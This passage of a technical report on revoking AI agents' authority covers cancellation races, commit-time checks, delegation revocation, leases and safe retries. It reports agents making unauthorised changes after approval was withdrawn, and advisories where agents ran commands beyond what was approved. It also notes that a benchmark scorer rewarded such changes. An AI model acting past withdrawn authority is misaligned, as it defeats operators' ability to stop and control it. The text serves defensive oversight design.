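| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No; it won't put its own time limit on a tool it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | Not applicable; people review actions only afterwards | Yes | The effect lands first, and the timeout error follows |
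| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the five Python frameworks, the effects after cancellation came from tools running on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Tools written so that Python can interrupt them stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. An operator can't tell from a cancel button which type of tool is running. Both versions of LangGraph also broke the third clause by repeating an earlier action when a run resumed.

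Actions take effect during an approval pause because the framework doesn't suspend parallel actions in the same step. In 1,000 random workflows that Khan generated in LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled after that step did. In a separate demonstration, a real web request went out 512 milliseconds before the scripted operator rejected it.

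This matters in practice only if models put such actions into one step. Khan had four models carry out three tasks in LangGraph, with 300 runs per model. An effect occurred during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

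Whenever a model combined the calls in one step, the action took effect during the pause. The differences between models therefore come entirely from how often they combine calls.

Khan chose these tasks because they tend to produce the problem, so the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for everyday work. On customer-service tasks from an outside benchmark, two models mostly made their changes one at a time. But GPT-4o issued both changes together in all 500 runs of tasks that called for two independent ones, such as deploying software and notifying a team. Two of the four models also date from 2024. A company can't rely on its current model's behavior, since a new model or a new type of task could change the rate even if the framework stays the same.

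Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program outside the framework. A tool must submit each effect to the gate and may act only after the gate releases it. Once the operator cancels a run, the gate drops any effects it was holding for approval and refuses all later ones from that run, even those submitted by a leftover thread. When Khan sent the same 1,200 runs through the gate, no effect occurred during a pause. The gate added about one millisecond per write.

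A gate is still needed with a sturdier workflow engine. On Temporal, which Marla and Bhatnagar used for their refunds, a job receives a cancellation only if it sends regular heartbeat signals. A job that sent none took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, but the same job stopped in time when it sent heartbeats.

### What has to be current at the commit point

A fence against withdrawn grants deals with one way in which an action can lose its authority. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out a fuller test called *commit-time authorization*. At the moment of commit, the system needs one complete and current justification for the exact effect it is about to produce. Applied to the shop's refund, the justification would have five parts:

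| Part | Question at the moment of commit |
|---|---|
| Grant | Is the permission to refund still in force? |
| Premises | Do the facts behind the approval still hold, for example that the customer has returned the goods? |
| Dependencies | Has every earlier step finished, such as a second manager's sign-off? |
| Binding | Is this the same customer, amount and operation that the manager approved? |
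| Eligibility | Is this run of the agent still allowed to act, or has someone cancelled it? |

Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories describing failures of this sort, all since fixed, in the coding and assistant agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the agent ran something that the approval did not cover, such as a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, an approval remained usable after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set doesn't show how common the problem is across the industry.

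Many web services can already check, at the moment of commit, that a record has not changed. A program can ask a service to change a record only if it is still at version 7, for example, which prevents the program from overwriting somebody else's edit. That check does not cover permission. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes its only approval. The software, destination and settings are unchanged, so the version check passes and the service publishes a release that nobody currently approves. The approval and the software belong to different owners, and either can change without the other.

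Checking each part of a justification separately can also fail. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force. A system that checks the parts separately finds an approval in force (3) and the current version (8, taken from approval 4), so it allows the change, although no approval in force covers version 8. Commit-time authorization avoids this by requiring all the parts to belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro produced this failure only in constructed cases, and it does not appear among the 17 advisories.

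The check also has to happen in the same indivisible operation as the effect. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a ticket service and a separate approval service, withdrawing the approval at different moments. Each combination of defence and timing gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Version check only | Change went through | Change went through |
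| Agent's software asks both services again before writing | Blocked | Change went through |
| Approval service issues a single-use reservation, which the ticket service uses up as it writes | Blocked | Blocked |

Because the reservation carries authority from one service to the other, a reservation that the approval service has already issued can remain valid after a withdrawal until it expires.

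### Whether agents notice the change themselves

The fence would be less urgent if agents stopped on their own once their authority was gone. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

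| Model | Unauthorised changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused to answer some of the requests.

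The column without a signal is partly unfair to the models, since they could not have detected some of the changes. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36, and in those 14 cases Sonnet still made 9 unauthorised changes and GPT made 8. The notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less, because most models seldom used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and no other model did so in more than half.

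Notices are therefore worth sending, but authority can be withdrawn after the agent's last chance to read one. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice occurred because it had issued the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. Frameworks can cause the same problem for any model. In LangChain, a widely used agent library, a person approves a pending call and the library then executes it without giving the model another turn. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts between approval and execution. LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes, while a version with the check refused all 28 in matching runs.

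In the most realistic test, agents fixed old bugs in a real software library, tested the fixes and published them. The owner revoked the production approval after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code was consistent, GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed all twelve of their production writes whose approval had been revoked. When the publishing step itself checked the approval, none of the twelve releases with revoked approval in the matching runs reached production, while all twelve properly approved releases in a control group did.

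Neither result is surprising, since a service that doesn't check grants has no basis for refusing a request. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In eleven of the twelve runs, they published to a staging area, a test site for which they held a separate grant, and in the other they stopped. Their instructions mentioned staging as the fallback, so this shows that a refusal need not prevent useful work when the operator has planned for it. An agent with no permitted alternative may not show the same restraint.

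Ordinary performance scores would not have revealed the problem. All the code in the twelve unauthorised releases passed its tests. In a separate customer-service benchmark, the official scorer gave full marks to changes that agents made after losing their authority, because it checked only the final state of the database.

### What the checks cost and what they assume

The checks are fast. On average, Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer at the admission step than a simpler program enforcing the same policy. The complete path through both services took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

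Refusals of legitimate work are likely to be a bigger problem. When 16 workers held approvals for the same version of the same record, the first write changed the version and the service refused the other 15. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the whole record, so some refusals happened because someone had edited a field that the agent never read. A company can write narrower rules, but it then has to work out which facts each approval depends on, and the policy won't protect against changes to any fact it leaves out.

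Another drawback is that an outage of Khan's gate halts every action that needs it, because an agent's tools must refuse to act when they cannot reach the gate. Refusing seems right for irreversible actions, but a company whose agents mostly send routine reminders may disagree.

Everything above assumes that every route to the effect passes through the check. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate can send its e-mail or payment directly, and the gate will have no record of it. To expose this mistake, Khan tested running the tools in an environment where the operating system lets them connect only to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with a network error the first time someone uses it. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, because a tool can write an instruction to a shared folder and let another program carry it out.

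### Sparing work that another grant supports

Agents often work for more than one principal, so withdrawing one grant of authority shouldn't stop everything downstream of it. The simplest rule is the one used in a production system that *xChk* (2026) describes, where deleting a parent agent revokes all its descendants and their API keys. This rule is sound if each agent has exactly one parent.

Suppose the shop's manager authorises a complaints agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to the same refund agent, and the refund agent delegates to a courier agent that collects returned goods. In the usual notation:

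- manager → complaints, manager → billing
- complaints → refund, billing → refund
- refund → courier

The manager withdraws only the delegation from the complaints agent to the refund agent. The refund agent can still trace its authority back to the manager through the billing agent, and so can the courier agent. Neither should lose any authority, but a rule that revokes the whole family of delegations would stop both.

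Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result precisely. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *e* the one that somebody withdraws, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "except those in". In words, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation. Applying this to the shop gives:

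| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that should lose authority | Agents that a family-wide rule would stop |
|---|---|---|
| complaints → refund | None | Refund, courier |
| billing → refund | None | Refund, courier |
| Both of these at once | Refund, courier | Refund, courier |
| manager → complaints | Complaints | Complaints, refund, courier |
| refund → courier | Courier | Courier |

In the third row, each of the two withdrawals on its own leaves everyone authorised, so software that works out each result separately and adds them together would revoke nobody. The refund agent would keep working with no valid delegation left. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and this method failed to revoke at least one agent in about 21% of them. Operators make several withdrawals at once in an emergency, so the software has to remove all the withdrawn delegations from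 the graph before working out who is still connected.

A rule can also stop too few agents. If the courier agent belongs to another company, a shop that revokes only the agents in its own registry will miss it, even when the courier's only authority came through the withdrawn delegation. In test workflows built with LangGraph, a rule confined to one company's agents missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct set of agents to stop crossed a company boundary.

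The same workflows produced 320 cases in which a shared agent still had another valid parent. VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320, while the family-wide rule revoked it every time. Each combination of workflow and input ran 20 times, so there were far fewer than 320 distinct situations. The result follows from the definition, so the tests mainly show that a framework's records can supply the graph required by the definition.

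VERA assumes that a delegation from either parent is enough for the refund agent to keep its authority. If the shop's policy requires complaints and billing to agree on each refund, withdrawing either delegation should stop the agent, but the formula lets it continue. The formula is also unsuitable when the refund agent itself is misbehaving or an attacker has stolen its key, because the operator then wants to stop the agent however many parents it has.

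Even if the refund agent keeps running, Zhu and Wang would not let a job it started for complaints continue merely because billing also trusts the agent, since work under a withdrawn grant could then pass as billing's. The job can continue only if the system makes a new decision that billing's current grant covers the same remaining operation, with no wider effect, and switches the job to that grant in one step. If billing's grant covers refunds up to $200, the agent keeps its authority for those, but the $1,000 refund job for complaints has to end.

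VERA's calculation covers only the withdrawals that a system has received, and Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of withdrawals to other software. The courier's company will keep treating the courier agent as authorised until it learns that the shop has withdrawn both delegations.

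## Combining time limits with active withdrawal

An expiry time protects the shop even if its withdrawal message never reaches the courier's company, because the time is part of the grant and the company can apply it without hearing from anyone. But expiry doesn't help an operator who wants to stop the agent now when the grant still has ten minutes left.

| Situation | Expiry | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
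| The withdrawal message is late or never arrives | Ends the grant at the fixed time | No effect until it arrives |
| The operator's control system is down | Ends the grant, and nobody can renew it | The operator can't send one |
| Nobody has noticed the problem | Ends the grant unless the issuer renews it | Nobody sends one |
| The agent must stop before the term ends | No help | Takes effect on arrival |
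| The provider has already accepted a request | No help unless the provider checks again before committing | No help unless the provider checks again before committing |

The third row matters because withdrawal depends on detection. Cui and colleagues replayed 11 constructed attacks on their bitcoin system, each with three requests from a compromised credential. When the operator relied on audit logs alone, withdrawal came too late or not at all for 20 of the 33 requests. Adding a decoy service that could expose a misused credential cut this to nine, but a false alarm also blocked three legitimate requests. A grant expires without any alarm, but expiry limits an unnoticed attack only if somebody checks the agent's conduct before renewing the grant.

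### Leases and clock error

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for file servers. A workstation that keeps a copy of a file receives a lease on it, perhaps for ten seconds. During that time, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed, the server waits for the lease to run out before making the change, so the crash delays other users by at most the length of the lease.

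An operator who withdraws a grant is in much the same position as that server. The operator asks the provider to confirm the withdrawal and, if no answer comes, waits for the grant to expire. After that, the provider should refuse new requests under the grant even if it never received the operator's message.

Waiting also helps an operator who has lost the list of outstanding grants. A file server that restarts after a crash doesn't need its list of leases if it has a record of the longest term it granted, because it can delay all changes for that long. Likewise, if no grant lasts more than five minutes, all ordinary grants will have expired five minutes after the issuer stops issuing them.

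Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, which relied on its server to send workstations a notice when a file had changed. If the notice failed to get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation could go on using the old copy. Workstations also checked for changes every ten minutes, which limited how long they could use an old copy.

Expiry relies on clocks instead of the network, and only some clock errors are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may treat a lease as expired while the workstation is still using it. A slow clock at the workstation has the same result. With the opposite errors, the workstation stops using the lease too early, which adds a few extra messages but does no harm.

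An agent's grant expires by the clock of whichever system checks it. If the provider's clock is five seconds slow, it accepts requests for five seconds after the true expiry time, so the operator should allow a margin before treating the grant as over. The clocks don't have to agree on the time of day if the server gives the term as a duration. In that case, Gray and Cheriton require only a known limit on how far each clock drifts.

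A very short lease may be useless to its holder, which loses the time the lease spent in transit and an allowance for clock error. A half-second lease that takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, with an allowance of 0.2 seconds, has no usable time left. Gray and Cheriton found that a term of zero, where the holder asks the server every time, is better than such a short term.

### How many effects can follow a withdrawal

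Suppose an agent can start at most *v* new operations a second. The operator withdraws the agent's grant when *R* seconds of its term remain, and the message takes *d* seconds to reach the system that checks the grant. At the moment of withdrawal, providers have accepted *m* requests that have not yet taken effect.

New operations can start until the message arrives or the grant expires, whichever comes first. That takes min(*d*, *R*) seconds, so the agent can start at most *v* · min(*d*, *R*) operations. The *m* accepted requests may also take effect. Together this gives

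later effects ≤ *v* · min(*d*, *R*) + *m*

Take an agent that starts 10 operations a second and has 4 accepted requests outstanding:

| Case | Calculation | Later effects, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds left, message arrives after 2 seconds | 10 × 2 + 4 | 24 |
| 300 seconds left, message never arrives | 10 × 300 + 4 | 3,004 |
| 30 seconds left, message never arrives | 10 × 30 + 4 | 304 |

Cutting the remaining time from 300 seconds to 30 makes no difference when the message arrives after two seconds, because the limit is 24 effects either way. If the message never arrives, the shorter time prevents up to 2,700 effects. Every row includes the four accepted requests, and the operator can reduce that number only by letting fewer requests run at once.

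The formula assumes that a system checks every new operation against both the expiry time and any withdrawal it has received. If an agent has even one unchecked route to the provider, it can keep using that route after expiry and withdrawal, and the formula then gives no limit. The formula also assumes that the issuer has been notified of the withdrawal. If the issuer keeps renewing the lease, *R* restarts each time.

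The rate *v* has to cover everything that acts under the grant. An agent with 20 helpers, each starting 10 operations a second, has a rate of 200 a second. A queue that releases a backlog all at once can exceed that, so the safest figure is the highest rate the checking system allows. When planning, an operator should also use the full term for *R*, because an emergency may come just after a renewal.

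### Limiting the number of operations

A credential can also expire after a set number of uses. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this with three other ways of ending an agent's permission, in a simulation that measures time in abstract steps called ticks. In the main test, an agent updating customer records at 100 operations per tick lost its permission at tick 0.

| Method | Setting | Limit on unauthorised operations | Result |
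|---|---|---|---|
| The authority notifies the agent at once ("eager") | Notice takes 5 ticks | Rate × delivery delay | 500 |
| The agent checks its permission periodically ("check-on-use") | Every 23 ticks | Rate × (delivery delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| Lease | 60 ticks | Rate × term | 6,000 |
| Operation count | 50 operations | The count | 50 |

Nothing in this test varied from run to run, so these results are the formulas calculated with the chosen settings. A lease of five ticks would have allowed 500 operations, the same as immediate notice. The figure of 2,400 assumes a delivery delay of one tick. With the five-tick delay used for immediate notice, it would be 2,800.

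The ranking changed in Parakhin's other tests. In a banking example, ten agents acted more slowly, and the authority withdrew permission at tick 100 of a 120-tick lease. With only 20 ticks left, the lease allowed about 30 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 15 for immediate notice, 32 for the operation count and 35 for periodic checks. In another test, a monitoring system withdrew permission after a sudden burst of activity. Periodic checks allowed the fewest unauthorised operations there, about 11, compared with 108 for immediate notice.

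The simulation can't show how often real networks lose a withdrawal message or whether real services count operations correctly. It had at most ten agents and no network failures that cut them off from the authority. Parakhin also points out that a compromised agent could use its remaining operations for whatever does the most damage. If it had fifty left, it could issue $50,000 in refunds of $1,000 each, which would do much more harm than correcting fifty phone numbers.

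Still, the argument for a count doesn't depend on the simulation. A faster agent uses up its 50 operations sooner and then has to ask for more, which the authority refuses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends such counts because nobody can guarantee that a withdrawal will reach every system in time. South calls withdrawing authority that agents have passed to other agents a "largely unsolved" problem.

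A count needs an expiry time as well, or an agent that acts once a week could keep a 50-use credential for almost a year. If *n* uses remain, the two limits combine to give

later effects ≤ min(*n*, *v* · min(*d*, *R*)) + *m*

With 50 uses left, the worst case in the earlier example falls from 3,004 effects to 54. This holds only if all services share one counter, because two services that each count to 50 would together allow 100 operations.

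### Permissions that outlive the withdrawal

Some systems turn a grant into a second permission, which may remain valid after the grant is withdrawn. One example is the single-use reservation that Santos-Grueiro's approval service gives to the ticket service. Santos-Grueiro proved that if a reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of a common time, the change can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that limit is 10.002 seconds. To stop the change sooner, the approval service needs a way to revoke the reservation itself, or the two services have to commit together. An operator using the exposure formula should add unused reservations to *m*. Six would raise the limit from 24 effects to 30.

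In the bitcoin prototype built by Cui and colleagues, activity can also continue after a time limit expires. Each program that requests payments holds a short lease. After the lease expires, the program can't obtain new permits to sign, but payments that already have a permit can still go through their remaining steps, such as broadcasting a signed payment or completing a delayed payout after its set number of blocks. The system still checks whether an operator has fenced the lease during these later steps.

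Suppose an operator discovers on Tuesday that somebody stole a lease that expired on Monday. Fencing the lease is still worthwhile because the system will then refuse to broadcast payments left over from Monday, although fencing can't stop an outsider who already holds a complete signature. The operator should therefore keep withdrawal records until all work under the grant has ended, even if the grant expired long before.

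Fencing a program can also free part of the wallet's budget. Cui and colleagues gave two programs, A and B, leases on the same wallet and then fenced only A. The system had not yet issued a permit for A's reservation of 50,000 satoshis, so it cancelled the reservation, and total commitments fell from 90,000 to 40,000. B then made two payments of 39,000 and needed the released money for the second. When the system had issued A's permit before the fence, the 50,000 correctly stayed charged to the budget, because the signed payment was still valid.

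A new lease does not give A a new budget. Without this rule, a program could spend its full allowance under each lease and leave the old payments unresolved. Budgets that reset each period have a related weakness, and Syed and colleagues warn that an hourly limit lets losses build up hour after hour. Cui and colleagues compared fixed periods with a rolling window, which always counts the most recent spending. Three payments of 49,000 satoshis went through around the boundary between two fixed periods, while the rolling window allowed two.

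### Web certificates as a precedent

Website operators have used expiry and withdrawal together for decades. A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until browsers stop accepting the certificate. The issuer can revoke the certificate by adding it to a published list or by reporting it as revoked when a browser checks online. Both methods require the browser to get the certificate's revocation status.

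Revoking web certificates has worked poorly. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, partly because lists of revoked certificates and online checks do not adequately protect users at the internet's present size. A page that loads material from many sites may need dozens of checks, some of which time out, and online checks also raise privacy concerns. The ballot's supporters noted that issuers don't consistently revoke certificates within 24 hours when required to, but described browsers' enforcement of expiry dates as "incredibly reliable".

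None of the 30 issuers that voted opposed the change, though five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported it. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. According to UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

Some issuers already go further. In January 2026, the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. Its announcement, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives unreliable revocation as a reason, since many users remain vulnerable until a revoked certificate expires. The short-lived certificates are optional. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that, in July 2026, most of its certificates still lasted 90 days and it planned a maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

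The forum has kept revocation and calls it "complementary". Using both time limits and revocation seems right for agents too, but certificate terms are far too long for them. An agent that starts 10 operations a second could start 5.76 million in 160 hours. Active withdrawal should also work better for agents than for websites, because a company can often list the few gateways and providers that accept its agent's requests, whereas a website can't reach every browser that might trust its certificate.

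### What short terms cost

Shorter leases give the issuer more renewals to process. If 10,000 agents hold 300-second leases and renew them with a third of the term left, the issuer handles 50 renewals a second. With 30-second leases, it handles 500. Smaller operation counts also mean more renewals. Parakhin gives the rate as one renewal for every 50 operations with a count of 50, and one for every 10 with a count of 10.

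The load may be acceptable. On the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, ten-second leases cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would have been if workstations had checked every time. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Renewing several leases together can reduce the load further. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues simulated web traffic and found that grouping leases could cut message traffic at servers by 40%.

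Outages are a harder problem, because agents can't renew their leases if the issuer fails, and they stop when the leases run out. Certbot, a program that renews certificates automatically, does so with a third of the lifetime left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. That leaves 30 days to repair a failed issuer before a 90-day certificate expires, and 80 hours before a 160-hour one does. If an agent renews a 30-second lease with a third left, there are only ten seconds to repair the issuer.

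No choice of term removes this conflict, because a provider that receives nothing from the issuer can't tell whether the issuer has broken down or a withdrawal has been lost. If the agent is allowed to keep working through a ten-minute outage, it can also keep working for ten minutes after a lost withdrawal.

Short time limits can also interrupt work that is going well. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 16 workers, each using a single-use reservation to change a different record. The table shows what share of the changes finished before their reservations expired.

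| Reservation lasts | All workers in one program, on a desktop | Separate program for each worker, on cloud machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0% | Not measured |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.13% or less | 95.5–96.75% |
| 300 milliseconds | Not measured | 99.95–100% |
| 1 second | About 98.6% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | Not measured |

Most of the difference at 100 milliseconds came from whether the workers shared a program. The typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds when they did, and about 21 milliseconds when they ran separate programs. If a company sets a short time limit without measuring its own delays, nearly all its legitimate work may fail.

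Longer jobs have the same difficulty on a larger scale. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over days or weeks. A single credential valid for the whole period would be a tempting target for a thief. It is safer to give the agent a lasting identity, which only establishes who it is, and a new short-lived grant of authority for each step.

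Steps that must happen together need a grant that covers them all. The agent that moves a traveller to a later flight, for example, shouldn't cancel the old ticket unless its grant will last long enough for it to buy the new one. Repairs need authority that continues after the agent's authority ends. In the bitcoin prototype, fencing a program's lease doesn't block the separately authorised recovery of its payouts.

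People may also respond badly to time limits they find too short. The Taiwanese certificate issuer TWCA abstained from the 2025 vote because it considered the drop from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". In its statement, reproduced in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it feared that some websites without automatic renewal would give up encrypted connections. A company whose agents keep failing may be tempted to give them permanent keys. If employees have to renew each grant by hand, they may approve everything without looking, a risk that South calls consent fatigue.

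### Choosing a term

An operator can start with the harm. Let *H* be the largest number of unwanted effects the company could accept if a withdrawal message never arrived. Rearranging the exposure formula gives the longest safe term:

term ≤ (*H* − *m*) / *v* − clock allowance

The examples below use invented figures and ignore the clock allowance.

| Agent's task | Can the company reverse it? | Rate | Accepted requests | Tolerable effects | Longest term |
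|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating customer records, with old versions saved | Yes | 10 a second | 4 | 604 | 60 seconds |
| Sending appointment reminders | No, but the harm is small | 1 a second | 2 | 122 | 2 minutes |
| Issuing refunds of up to $1,000 | Sometimes | 1 a minute | 1 | 5 | 4 minutes |
| Sending medical records to outsiders | No | 1 a minute | 0 | 0 | None is short enough |

The refund agent can have a longer term than the record-updating agent, even though each of its mistakes costs more, because it works much more slowly. Reversibility affects *H*. A company can tolerate hundreds of wrong changes to records if it can restore the old versions in one operation, but perhaps not if an employee has to correct each one by hand.

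The longest safe term may be shorter than the job takes or than the outages the agent has to work through. The company can then slow the agent down, reduce the maximum refund or limit the number of operations. Halving the agent's rate doubles the longest safe term. If none of these options is acceptable, the company should decide before an emergency whether it prefers interrupted work or a larger possible loss.

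Parakhin recommends immediate notice for financial operations, but acknowledges that if the agent can't be reached, the system may be left waiting or the agent may carry on. Notice alone therefore seems risky for payments. An expiry time would at least end the agent's permission without needing a reply from the agent.

An agent should get a separate single-use permission for each action with serious, irreversible effects, such as disclosing medical records. The system that sends the records should check immediately before sending that the permission has not been withdrawn. Each permission should last just long enough for its action to finish. In Santos-Grueiro's cloud tests, this took well under a second, but a slower provider may need several seconds.

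## Deciding whether to retry when the outcome is unknown

At 12:00:10 the shop's software is due to send the $1,000 refund again. The operator has withdrawn the grant, and the provider's acknowledgement of the first request never arrived. If somebody looks up the refund on the provider's system and gets "not found", that doesn't prove the refund failed.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that fit this answer. The first request may have ended without doing anything, it may still be running and take effect later, or the refund may have committed but the lookup is reading an out-of-date copy of the records.

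| What happened to the first request | Refunds after a new request | Refunds after no further request | Refunds after a retry with the original key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ended without an effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It is still running and will commit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It committed, but the lookup is out of date | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the provider honours the idempotency key.

A positive answer is much better evidence. If the lookup finds a refund that carries the shop's own reference, the refund exists. But an error message doesn't prove failure. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says to treat the outcome as unknown after a 500 response, a general server error, because the operation may have taken effect.

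### Why looking again may not settle it

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that lookups alone can't always prevent a duplicate. The proof covers a service without idempotency keys and a recovery policy that can read, wait and resend. If the policy always completes the job within *T* seconds of the timeout when the first request never ran, it must send a second request within that time in every such case.

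Now suppose that the first request did survive and will take effect *δ* seconds after the timeout, while lookups run *λ* seconds behind. Until then, every lookup returns the same answer as if the request had never run, so the policy sends its second request here too. The customer therefore receives two refunds whenever

*δ* > *T* + *λ*

A more capable model can't avoid this, because it has no information that distinguishes the two cases. It would help if the provider guaranteed that a request takes effect within Δ seconds or not at all. An empty lookup after Δ + *λ* seconds would then prove that the request had not taken effect. Few services document such a limit.

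Li measured how well waiting works on simulated services. The percentages show how often every required effect happened exactly once.

| Policy | Requests arrive 90 seconds late | Delays range from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average task time with the varying delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 minute, then look | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | Not measured | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
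| Attach a key to every write | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works well if the provider's longest delay is short and known. The exact figures for varying delays depend on the distribution Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests that arrive after the wait ends.

### Authority, late effects and evidence

Marla and Bhatnagar separate three questions that software should answer before it resumes an interrupted action:

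- Is a new attempt authorised now?
- Can the earlier attempt still take effect?
- Is there evidence good enough to close the record?

For the shop at 12:00:05, the answers are no, possibly and no. Each question needs a separate answer because a valid grant from the manager doesn't show whether the first refund went through, and proof that the first refund failed doesn't restore a grant the manager has withdrawn.

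RetryBench gives two conditions that can justify a retry. Either the original key still protects against a duplicate, or there is proof that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't have one later. Marla and Bhatnagar also require current permission to write. Together, this gives

retry allowed = authorised now AND (original key still works OR first attempt provably ended without effect)

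Some systems let software resend a request under a permission it obtained earlier, and Marla and Bhatnagar acknowledge that their rule is stricter. Their rule suits an operator who withdrew the grant for a reason. Under it, the shop must not send the refund at 12:00:10, whatever the lookup shows.

### What the service offers

The evidence an operator can get depends on the service. Marla and Bhatnagar distinguish three contracts:

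| What the service offers | What can resolve a lost acknowledgement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses duplicates for a limited time | A retry with the original key, if still authorised | The key may have expired |
| Answers status queries but doesn't suppress duplicates | A lookup that finds the effect | An empty answer may come before a late effect |
| Neither | Only evidence that the operator already has | The outcome may stay unknown |

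Some operations, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed", are safe to repeat without a key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) shows why this can't be assumed for other operations. A second call to add a product to a shopping cart may create an unwanted duplicate, or it may be necessary because the agent has emptied the cart since the first call.

How long a service suppresses duplicates varies widely. Chargebee, a billing company, recognises a repeated key for 30 minutes, and Lead Bank for 48 hours. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in the first version of its interface and uses a 30-day window in the second. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* warns that, in the first version, reusing a key after Stripe has removed it starts a new request. That request could duplicate the original action. Stripe tells businesses to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the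 old key or a new one, and to find out what happened.

A draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each service decide how long to keep a key. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the sender therefore has to check that its longest possible delay between attempts is shorter than this period. Suppose a refund times out at 5 p.m. on Friday and the agent waits for a manager until 9 a.m. on Monday. The retry comes 64 hours later, when the key has expired at Lead Bank and may have been removed at Stripe.

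### What an idempotency key leaves open

A key identifies an operation but doesn't authorise it. If the shop resends the refund with its original key at 12:00:10, the provider recognises the refund from 12:00:03 and returns the stored result without moving any more money. But if the first request had never arrived, the same message would issue a refund eight seconds after the operator withdrew the grant. The sender can't know in advance which will happen, so resending requires write permission even when the purpose is only to learn the outcome.

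An idempotency key can also prevent a duplicate without revealing the outcome. Stripe's v1 API stores a 500 error and returns it to every retry with the same key, even if the operation took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a test system after an action took effect but before the system recorded its completion. With duplicate suppression but no reconciliation, the system created no duplicates but couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes. With reconciliation, it determined the outcome in all 100.

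A key does not prevent a duplicate action if the agent retries with a new key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a state saved before it made a payment. The agent rewrote the payment request with a different reference, so the simulated bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

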